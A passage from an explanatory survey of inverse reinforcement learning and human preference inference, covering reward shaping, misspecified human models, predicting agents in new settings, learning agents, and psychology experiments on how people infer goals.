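| Trained a network to imitate a noisily rational one | 74% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 91% | 59% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 88% | 62% |
| Learned it with the rewards, without that start | 3% | 71% |
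| Used exact rational planning, with no network | 96% | 25% |

The machine that started without any assumption of rationality predicted best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. The theorem shows that this can happen. The learned planner and the learned rewards fitted the behaviour together, but the rewards were no use with any other planner. Exact rational planning gave the best rewards and the worst predictions. High accuracy is hard to reach on these grids because several moves are often equally good, so the 25% may look worse than it is. The same contrast appears for all six simulated people who made no random errors.

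Shah and colleagues concluded that their methods gained less from learning people's biases than they lost by using a neural network in place of exact planning. But exact planning does better only when people make few random errors. Its score fell to 9% for two of the simulated people who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues also warned that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that both of their methods share.

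### Ambiguity about a rational person

Even with exact knowledge of the planner, two milder ambiguities would remain. The first is *scaling*. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change a perfectly rational person's choices. (In the softmax formula, halving $\beta$ cancels the doubling.) This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

The other ambiguity is *reward shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another:

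$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next situations. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In effect, the change adds a reward when the person enters a situation and takes it back when they leave. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard theorem that, for a softmax chooser, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a change of this kind.

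Suppose someone can walk to the office through a park or along a road. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and let $\Phi$ be 5 in the park and 0 everywhere else:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the path into the park | −1 | 4 |
| Walk from the park to the office | −1 | −6 |
| Take the road to the office | −3 | −3 |
| Walk from a muddy lane to the office | −4 | −4 |

Both columns give −2 for the park and −3 for the road, so both predict that the person will usually go through the park. Suppose the council reroutes the path into the muddy lane. The true rewards give −5 for the path and −3 for the road, so the person will usually switch to the road. But the shaped rewards still include the advance for entering the park, even though the path no longer goes there. They therefore give 0 for the path and predict that the person will stay on it.

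Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For the commuter who takes road A on 90% of days, the rewards are about −0.1 for A and −2.3 for B, and the softmax formula returns exactly 90% and 10%. The same method can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It is much like the greedy explanation of the cake shop, since whatever the person usually does counts as rewarding in itself.

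Econometricians deal with shaping by adding a condition. The usual one is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known, often by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust report a newer condition from 2026, due to van der Laan and colleagues. The analyst needs only some known way of behaving whose average reward is zero in every situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states a more general form:

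$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, R(s,a) = g(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the known way of behaving and $g(s)$ is its average reward in situation $s$, which can be any known number. If the analyst also knows $\gamma$ and what each action leads to, only one reward function satisfies the condition and fits the behaviour.

From the commuter's behaviour, we can infer only that road A is worth 2.2 more than road B. If we assume that B is worth 0, A is worth 2.2. If we assume that tossing a coin between them is worth 0 on average, A is worth 1.1 and B is worth −1.1. Assuming an average value is useful when no single action has an obvious value. In medicine, for example, an analyst may not know what any one treatment is worth, but hospital records may show how patients in each condition fared on average under standard care.

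Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. Some questions can be answered without the exact reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the logarithm trick is enough to work out how much better one policy would be than another, as long as the environment doesn't change.

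This all assumes softmax choice. If people choose in some other way, the conditions still pick out exactly one reward function, but it may not be theirs. The analyst also cannot detect a wrong condition from past behaviour, because the model fits that behaviour perfectly whatever value the analyst gives to doing nothing. The conditions solve the problem of shaping, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that the planner is unknown too. Watching a rational person in enough environments would remove the ambiguity about rewards, apart from scaling, but more observation would not solve the problem of the unknown planner, because their theorem already assumes that the machine knows the person's behaviour in every situation.

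### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Prediction has a related limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far past behaviour determines what an agent will do when circumstances change. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics would apply equally to a person who met their assumptions:

- The agent has a world model, meaning beliefs about what causes what.
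- Those beliefs are correct about the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer has watched it.
- It always chooses the decision that it expects to give the most utility.
- The observer can see how much utility each outcome brings.

Under the last assumption, the observer already knows what the agent wants, which is information the machine in the cake-shop example lacked. But the observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen in the new setting.

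In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. An observer has watched it treat a population in which 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for half of those patients and treatment 1 works for all of them. The system now has to treat people who take a second drug, which gives all of them that blood pressure.

Patients who had that blood pressure naturally may differ in other ways from those who have it only because of the drug, so the system won't necessarily choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that match everything seen so far. Under one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer can't tell which set the system has, so it can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

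Their main theorem identifies when an observer can rule a decision out. Let $Y$ be 1 if a treatment works and 0 if it fails, and let $z$ be the value that the change gives to the variable $Z$, here blood pressure. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Z = z,\, Y = 1) + P_{d^*}(Z = z,\, Y = 0) > 1$$

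The subscripts show which decision the agent made. The formula compares the worst case for $d$ with the best case for $d^*$. At worst, $d$ works only for the patients who already had $Z = z$ and for whom it worked. At best, $d^*$ works for everyone except those who already had $Z = z$ and for whom it failed. If the worst case for $d$ is still better, no beliefs consistent with the data could lead the agent to choose $d^*$.

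In the example, the sum for ruling out treatment 0 is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the sum for ruling out treatment 1 is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. Neither is above 1. The observer could infer more if the new setting resembled the old one. Suppose 90% of the original patients had that blood pressure, and that among all patients, 80% both had it and did well on treatment 1, while 50% both had it and did badly on treatment 0. The sum for ruling out treatment 0 would then be 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the observer could rule it out.

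If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, no amount of data will let the observer rule out either treatment. Watching the agent in several settings narrows down the beliefs it might have.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows how hard it can be to infer from people's choices what they believe their actions lead to. Suppose an observer knew which actions would be best under every possible reward function that depends only on the situation and the action. The observer could work out how much better one action was than another, but usually not where each action led. That would generally require seeing choices under rewards that depend on where an action leads.

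Bellot and colleagues also considered an observer who isn't sure what the agent wants. Suppose the medical system is pursuing its own idea of health, and that when the test result the observer sees is good, the two agree at least 90% of the time. The upper limit on treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1, in expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, then rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If the observer knows of no link between the test result and what the system wants, the limit is 1, and the data provide no information about its choice.

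An agent is harder to predict in a new setting when we don't know what it wants, as supporters of intent-based prediction claim. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because their machine is given what the person would do in every setting. No real observer could learn that just by watching.

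## When a better predictor is a worse guide to preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even perfect prediction doesn't settle what a person wants. In practice, models of people are imperfect, and engineers work to improve them. They can easily measure how well a model forecasts actions but can rarely check what people want. Milli and Dragan found a case with real people in which better forecasts didn't bring better inferences about preferences, and then proved that, in general, the one doesn't guarantee the other.

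### Literal and pedagogic people

The study concerns people who know that a robot is learning from them. Suppose a robot knows that it may cross the pavement but doesn't know whether it may cross the grass, and someone is about to show it a route. If the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who only wants to arrive, is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic* person, who also wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

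A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. Suppose both robots start with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot's probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The pedagogic robot's probability falls to 0 because a teacher would have used the grass. This robot infers too much if the person was literal, and the literal robot infers too little if the person was pedagogic.

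Milli and Dragan proved that concluding too much is never the better of these two mistakes. Write $U$ for a payoff that person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Its first subscript is for the person and its second for the robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible response to the pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person.
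2. The pedagogic person behaves so as to teach the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as the literal person does.
3. The literal robot is the best possible response to the literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.

We can check this on the grass. Let the penalty be the squared gap between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 or 0), averaged over the two cases:

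| Person | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The person in the proof can be irrational in any way, provided that their attempt to teach doesn't make things worse for the literal robot, but each robot must respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes it is working with. In the ranking, a pedagogic person's best partner is still a pedagogic robot.

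### Sixty people on coloured tiles

To see whether this holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used data from a 2016 experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants moved around grids that had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Stepping on a given colour either was safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. One group collected points only for their own moves. The other group, the teachers, were told that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards the teachers' own bonus. The teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

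The robots had to infer which of the eight reward functions a participant had. The literal robot used the usual softmax model. The pedagogic robot assumed that people also earn something for each move that teaches:

$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\big)$$

Here $b_t(r)$ is the probability that a literal robot would give to the true reward function before move $t$, and $\kappa$ is how much the person cares about teaching.

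As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with the literal group. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate with the people who were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is safest to conclude only that the literal robot did no worse. Even this is surprising, because the pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did. In simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

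Part of the reason is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers in which 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the full explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways the simulation didn't include.

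The obvious fix was a better model of the teachers. Milli and Dragan blended the two models, so that each move followed the pedagogic one with probability $\alpha$. The best value for the group was 0.5, but even a blend with 1% of one model and 99% of the other predicted the teachers far better than either model alone. This is presumably because each pure model gave almost no chance to some of the moves people made. When they gave the blend to the pedagogic robot, its inferences were no more accurate than before, even though it now had a much better predictor of the teachers.

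### Nine reaches for a cup or a phone

Milli and Dragan next showed that a better predictor can make inferences worse. Over a set of examples, they measure predictive accuracy by the *predictive likelihood* $\prod_i m(x_i \mid \theta_i)$ and inferential accuracy by the *inferential likelihood* $\prod_i P_m(\theta_i \mid x_i)$. Here $m$ is the human model, $\theta_i$ is the true reward function behind action $x_i$, and $P_m$ is the probability given by Bayes' rule under that model.

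Their counterexample is abstract, but the person at the table fits it well. The cup is on the left and the phone on the right, and the person can reach left, right or towards the middle. The data are nine reaches:

| What the person wanted | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models give these probabilities:

| Model 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
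|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Phone | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

| Model 2 | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Phone | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We score each model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the nine reaches. Model 1 scores $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3 = 64/19683$, which is four times Model 2's score of $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5 = 16/19683$.

For inference, suppose that the cup and the phone start out equally likely. Under both models a reach to the left can only mean the cup and a reach to the right can only mean the phone, so those six reaches contribute a factor of 1 each. That leaves the three reaches to the middle. Under Model 1 they are uninformative, and the true goal gets a probability of 1/2 each time, for a score of 1/8. Under Model 2 a middle reach means the phone with probability 2/3. The person wanted the cup once and the phone twice,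 so the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

This beats Model 1's 0.125. (The published proof has a misprint here. It gives the last figure as $(1/3)(2/3)^3$, which is about 0.099 and would refute the claim. Only two middle reaches were for the phone, so the exponent should be 2.)

Model 1's probabilities are exactly the frequencies in the data, so no model could predict these reaches better. It scores lower on inference because the calculation starts from even odds, although the person wanted the phone in six cases out of nine. Model 2 overestimates how often someone who wants the phone reaches for the middle, and this error happens to offset the wrong starting odds. If we start from the correct odds of 1/3 and 2/3 instead, Model 1 scores 4/27, or about 0.148, and Model 2 scores 16/125, or 0.128. In general, when the human model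 and the starting odds both match the data exactly, no other model can score higher on inference. A better predictor can therefore do worse on inference only when the human model or the starting odds are wrong, which is always the case with models of people.

A better predictor can be worse at inferring goals even when both models start with the same odds for each goal. Suppose that every reach has a direction, which depends on the goal, and a speed, which doesn't. Model A gives the usual speed a probability of 0.9 but treats both directions as equally likely. Model B gives the direction of the wanted object a probability of 0.8 but treats two speeds as equally likely. When the person reaches for that object at the usual speed, A's probability for the movement is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so A is the better predictor. But A leaves the probability of the true goal at 0.5,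 while B raises it to 0.8.

Both examples work because the predictive score looks only at the forecasts for the true goal, whereas Bayes' rule compares those forecasts with the forecasts for the other goals. Anything that is equally likely whatever the person wants, like the speed of the hand, cancels out of the comparison. A developer can therefore work for months on a model's forecasts of speed, watch its predictive score climb, and learn nothing more about which object anybody wants. (Studies of simulated driving have found a related split, in which better predictions led to worse driving plans.)

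### How much harm a small error can do

If some error in the human model is inevitable, it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one hopeful one. The paper measures a model's error by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the person's true policy, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, averaged over the person's actions. The divergence is zero for a perfect model, and about 0.04 if someone turns left 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%.

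A discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a dial. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the reward function a machine would infer differs from that person's actual one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

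The paper's illustration has a dial that runs from 0 to 1. A parameter $\theta$ near 0 means that the person wants low settings, and one near 1 means high settings. The person turns the dial to 1, so the machine infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But suppose that people who want very low settings also greatly overvalue a tiny range of settings around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the overall probabilities, so the assumed model is almost right. However, the one recorded action falls inside that range, so $\theta$ may really be close to 0.

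Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet such people. The quirk has to sit exactly on the actions in the data, and the person must be very unlikely to do almost the same thing a hair's breadth away. Their hopeful answer rules out quirks of this kind by assumption, and bounds the error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}$$

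Here $\theta^*$ is the true value, and the divergence is an average over the situations that the person gets into. The bound needs two assumptions:

- Exactly one reward function fits the data best. This sets aside all the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping and scaling.
- Both the true policy and the assumed one are *strongly log-concave*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$.

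The second assumption means that once an action has become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. This is often plausible. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid on which going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

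The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so an engineer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself. Hong and colleagues write that under these assumptions a better human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but the theorem shows only that the upper bound falls. The actual error could rise for a while beneath it, so a reversal like the one with the cup and the phone is still possible.

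For two particular biases, they also worked out how large the divergence can get. One is a false belief about what one's actions lead to, and the other is shortsightedness. In both cases the limit is proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be enormous. For false beliefs it is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. In the grids they used for testing, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, this comes to 100,000. A guarantee that loose says almost nothing about the size of a real error, so the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments.

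In the grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of slipping on each move. The machine had to infer what the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and so headed for the goal too readily, while others were shortsighted and settled for the stopping point. In a second test, on the video game Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In both tests, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergences grew.

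Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled play and used it as a stand-in for the true human policy. They started with a model of near-perfect play and blended in more and more of the imitation, and their estimate of the landing pad's position kept improving.

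This is reassuring, but it was the easiest kind of improvement, because each step mixed in more of the right answer. Engineers don't have that answer, so they change the model in whatever way raises its predictive score. When Milli and Dragan did that, the inferences did not change. The machine also had only one number to infer in each test.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the set-up. In most real cases, more than one reward function ties for the best fit, and Hong and colleagues left open when log-concavity should hold. Skalse and Abate also reject the distance between parameters as a measure of error. Suppose someone values tea at 0.1 and coffee at 0. An estimate of 0 for tea and 0.1 for coffee is only 0.14 away but reverses the preference. An estimate of 10 for tea and 0 for coffee is 9.9 away,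 but a machine that relied on it would always serve the right drink because it still ranks tea above coffee.

Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that, by this measure, a very mild error in the human model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a coarser test, which only classifies two reward functions as equivalent or not. It found that the noisily rational model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, the maximum causal entropy model tolerates fewer, and the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none.

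### Training a model to infer goals

If predictive likelihood is the wrong target, developers could train a model on inferential likelihood instead. Milli and Dragan warn that this makes the optimisation much trickier, because every update has to account for every possible goal. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019) trained maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning models this way in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*.

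The usual training adjusts the weights so that the recorded movements become as likely as possible given their goals. Gaurav and Ziebart cut each movement short and adjusted the weights so that the true goal $g$ became as likely as possible given the part $s$ that was left:

$$\nabla \log P(g \mid s) = \nabla \log P(s \mid g) - \sum_{g'} P(g' \mid s)\, \nabla \log P(s \mid g')$$

$\nabla$ is the direction in which to change the weights. The first term is the usual training, which makes the movement more likely for the true goal. The second term subtracts whatever would make the movement more likely on average across all the goals, each counted in proportion to its current probability. Improvements that apply equally to every goal, like a better forecast of the hand's speed, cancel out.

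This training can get stuck in a local optimum, so Gaurav and Ziebart started from the weights that the usual training had found. That way, the result could be no worse than those weights by the new measure on the training examples. Starting from zero or from random weights gave nearly the same result.

They tested the method on two sets of recordings. In one, 18 people guided a robot's arm towards hanging balls by moving their own arms. The other came from 120 videos of everyday activities, such as making cereal. The table shows how often each method picked the right goal:

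| Share of the movement seen | Pointing, usual training | Pointing, trained on goals | Everyday, usual training | Everyday, trained on goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 35.7% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| 60% | 64.3% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

The 28-point gain at 60% of a pointing movement is large, and it comes early enough for a robot to use. But the pointing percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, allowing for rounding, so they may be based on very few test movements. On the everyday activities, the new training also had lower recall at the 40% mark. Recall is the share of each kind of case that a method catches, and it averaged 81% across the kinds, compared with 91% for the usual training.

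This training does not ensure that the model stays good at forecasting movements, so a robot that also has to avoid the hand might need a second model. The method needs examples in which the true goal is known, and these are much easier to collect for reaching than for preferences.

One way to get such examples for preferences is to use language models instead of people and assign them preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 personas with different priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models played three games in which these priorities conflict. The researchers used the models' choices to infer both preferences and habits, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. Allowing for those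 habits improved predictions of held-out choices, compared with assuming optimal planning. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions but differed from them on particular points, depending on the model and the game. The right answer is still a little uncertain, because a mismatch could mean that the inference failed or that the language model didn't adopt the priorities it was given.

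### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person's policy stays the same while the machine observes them. Someone who has just joined a music service may not know yet whether they like folk. Their early choices are partly experiments, and a machine that treats those choices as settled tastes will infer the wrong preferences.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that people who are still learning can also be unusually informative about their preferences. In its smallest example, a person picks one of two actions and receives an apple or a banana. Suppose the fruit is random whichever action they pick. An expert knows this, so their choice reveals nothing about their taste. A learner doesn't know it, so if they get a banana and repeat the action, they probably like bananas, and if they switch,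 they probably wanted an apple. The expert's behaviour is easier to predict because it doesn't change, but here only the learner's behaviour shows what they want.

The same effect can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. Giles and Chan built a small task with four reward functions that lead a noisily rational expert to behave identically. Watching the expert for 500 rounds left all four equally likely, but watching one kind of learner identified the right one when the learner's choices were fairly reliable. On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$) but less informative when choices were reliable ($\beta = 10$).

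But the machine has to model the person as a learner. The true reward function, one of 25 candidates, started at a probability of 4%. When the machine modeled noisy learners as experts, that probability was barely higher after 181 rounds, and the result was no better when it modeled experts as learners. The early rounds were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm than ignoring the learning. All of these learners were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn as the simulated learners did.

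In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what a machine can be sure of inferring about a learner's preferences from its behaviour alone. This depends on what the machine may assume about how the learner learns. A weak assumption is that the learner has *no regret* in the long run. Let $f(T)$ be the total that the best single option would have earned over $T$ choices, minus what the learner earned. The learner has no regret if $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per choice goes to zero.

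Under this assumption, the machine can find the learner's favourite option by a crude method. At each step, it guesses that the learner likes only the option they chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses earns at most $1 + f(T)$ less in total than always choosing the best option. The machine repeats the learner's mistakes one step late, and the extra 1 covers its first guess, when it has nothing to copy.

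No method can be sure of recovering a learner's preferences about options they never try. Someone who plays only jazz from the first day may dislike every other kind of music, or may like them all just as much. They have no regret in either case. Any estimate will be far from at least one of these possibilities, and more observation won't bring it closer. This matters as soon as the jazz runs out and the service has to pick something else.

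We get a stronger result if we also assume that the learner makes softmax choices based on their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. The machine can then use the logarithm trick from the example of the commuter's two roads. It takes the logarithm of each option's share of the past choices, divides by $\beta$, and adds the same constant to each result so that they sum to a fixed total.

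Suppose a listener picks between jazz and folk at random for their first 100 songs and then picks jazz 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the true gap between the two rewards is $\ln 9$, or 2.20. After 1,000 songs, jazz has had 86% of the plays, and the machine infers a gap of 1.82. After 10,000 songs, jazz's share is 89.6% and the inferred gap is 2.15. The first 100 songs still count, but their effect shrinks as the total grows.

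Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero. If the learner's own errors add up to about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ choices, the machine's add up to about $\sqrt{T \log T}$. The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it is weak for options the learner rarely picks. The researchers conjecture a similar guarantee for how closely the choices predicted from the inferred rewards match those predicted from the true ones. The machine must also know $\beta$, because it can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards using the counts.

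## Experiments on how people read each other's goals

After watching someone for a few seconds, people usually agree on what that person wants, even though behaviour alone can't establish it. Psychologists have studied how they do this. If people use the same model of others to predict actions and to infer goals, their predictions and inferences should be consistent. They might instead use a separate method for each.

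### Circles in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested their theory on adults who watched an animated circle move around a maze. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people saw three possible goals and a wall in the way. The animation paused before the circle arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some mazes, the wall had a gap giving a short cut to B. If the circle went around the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even when its latest steps fit both equally well. A circle heading for B would have used the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path left people undecided between A and B.

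In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete one or more trips and then rated two paths it might take from a new starting place. One path was direct, and the other went through a place where the alien might have stopped before.

The researchers compared these judgements with four models. Three of them worked backwards from the whole path, using softmax choice, and differed in the kinds of goal they allowed. The fourth looked only at the latest movement. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

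| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Later path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The forecasts in the third experiment depended on how often the alien had made the same detour. Suppose an observer gives a 1% chance that a neighbour's route home includes an errand at a certain shop. The neighbour passes the shop on 90% of trips if they have the errand and on 10% if they don't. Bayes' rule then gives:

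| Trips seen, all past the shop | Probability of the errand | Forecast that the next trip passes the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |

One detour could be chance, but several detours to the same place from different starting points are hard to explain unless the person had something to do there. People's predictions closely followed this pattern.

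These are very high correlations, but no single model achieved them in all three experiments. The model that best matched people's goal judgements did poorly at matching their forecasts. Baker and colleagues suggest that people first work out which kind of goal best explains everything they have seen in an experiment. The researchers calculated which model best explained the circles' movements in each experiment, and it was always the one that best matched people's ratings. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it to resolve a puzzle in their own results.

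The third experiment also asked only for forecasts, and the researchers took a forecast of a detour as the sign that a participant had inferred a stop. No participant both judged an alien's goal and forecast its path. The experiments therefore show that inverse planning can describe both goal judgements and forecasts, but not that a person's forecasts follow from their own beliefs about the goal.

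The model that used only the latest movement did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, found something similar when participants watched an actor reach for one of 18 objects on a table and guessed which one. Early in a reach, a model that simulated the movement of the actor's upper body matched people's guesses slightly better than simpler rules did. Later in the reach, extending the curve of the wrist's path was enough. People may reason backwards from a plan mainly when an easier cue isn't available.

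Infants seem to have some of this ability. In a 1998 study, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place than when it reached for the same toy in the new place. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise, so these infants apparently expected the hand to reach for the same toy in its new place.

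Baker and colleagues also describe work by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others with infants up to a year old, who watched simple shapes move around a screen. Given any two of the surroundings, the movement and the goal, the infants could infer the third. This is good evidence that prediction and inference are linked, since the infants seem to use the same simple expectation of efficient movement for both. Gergely and colleagues thought this expectation required no idea of what the shape believed.

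### A walk past the donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied what people infer when someone may be misinformed or weak-willed. They used a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, one of them close to the shortest route to the café.

They modelled temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k$ is 1, a donut is worth 10 to someone, and a meal at the café is worth 16. The donut shop is 5 steps away and the café is 7. At the start, the donut's discounted value is 10/6 = 1.67 and the meal's is 16/8 = 2, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut's value is 10 and the meal's, with the café still 2 steps away, is only 16/3 = 5.3, so the person goes in for a donut.

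Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this *naive*. A *sophisticated* person with the same preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is 8 steps long, the café is worth 16/9 = 1.78 at the start, still more than the donut.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area, and they saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then saw either the naive path or the sophisticated one and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. In the second experiment, 71 other people saw similar paths without that background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop, liked the farther one better, or had hoped to eat at the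 noodle shop and found it closed. People's inferences from a path thus depended heavily on what else they knew about the walker.

The third experiment tested whether people assume that someone prefers what they choose most often. Fifty people saw one walker make three trips, two ending at the donut chain and one at the café by the long route, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error they report, 7 points either way, includes an even split. (For 50 yes-or-no answers, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points.) Still, if people simply judged preference by frequency, nearly everyone would have answered "donuts", but about half didn't.

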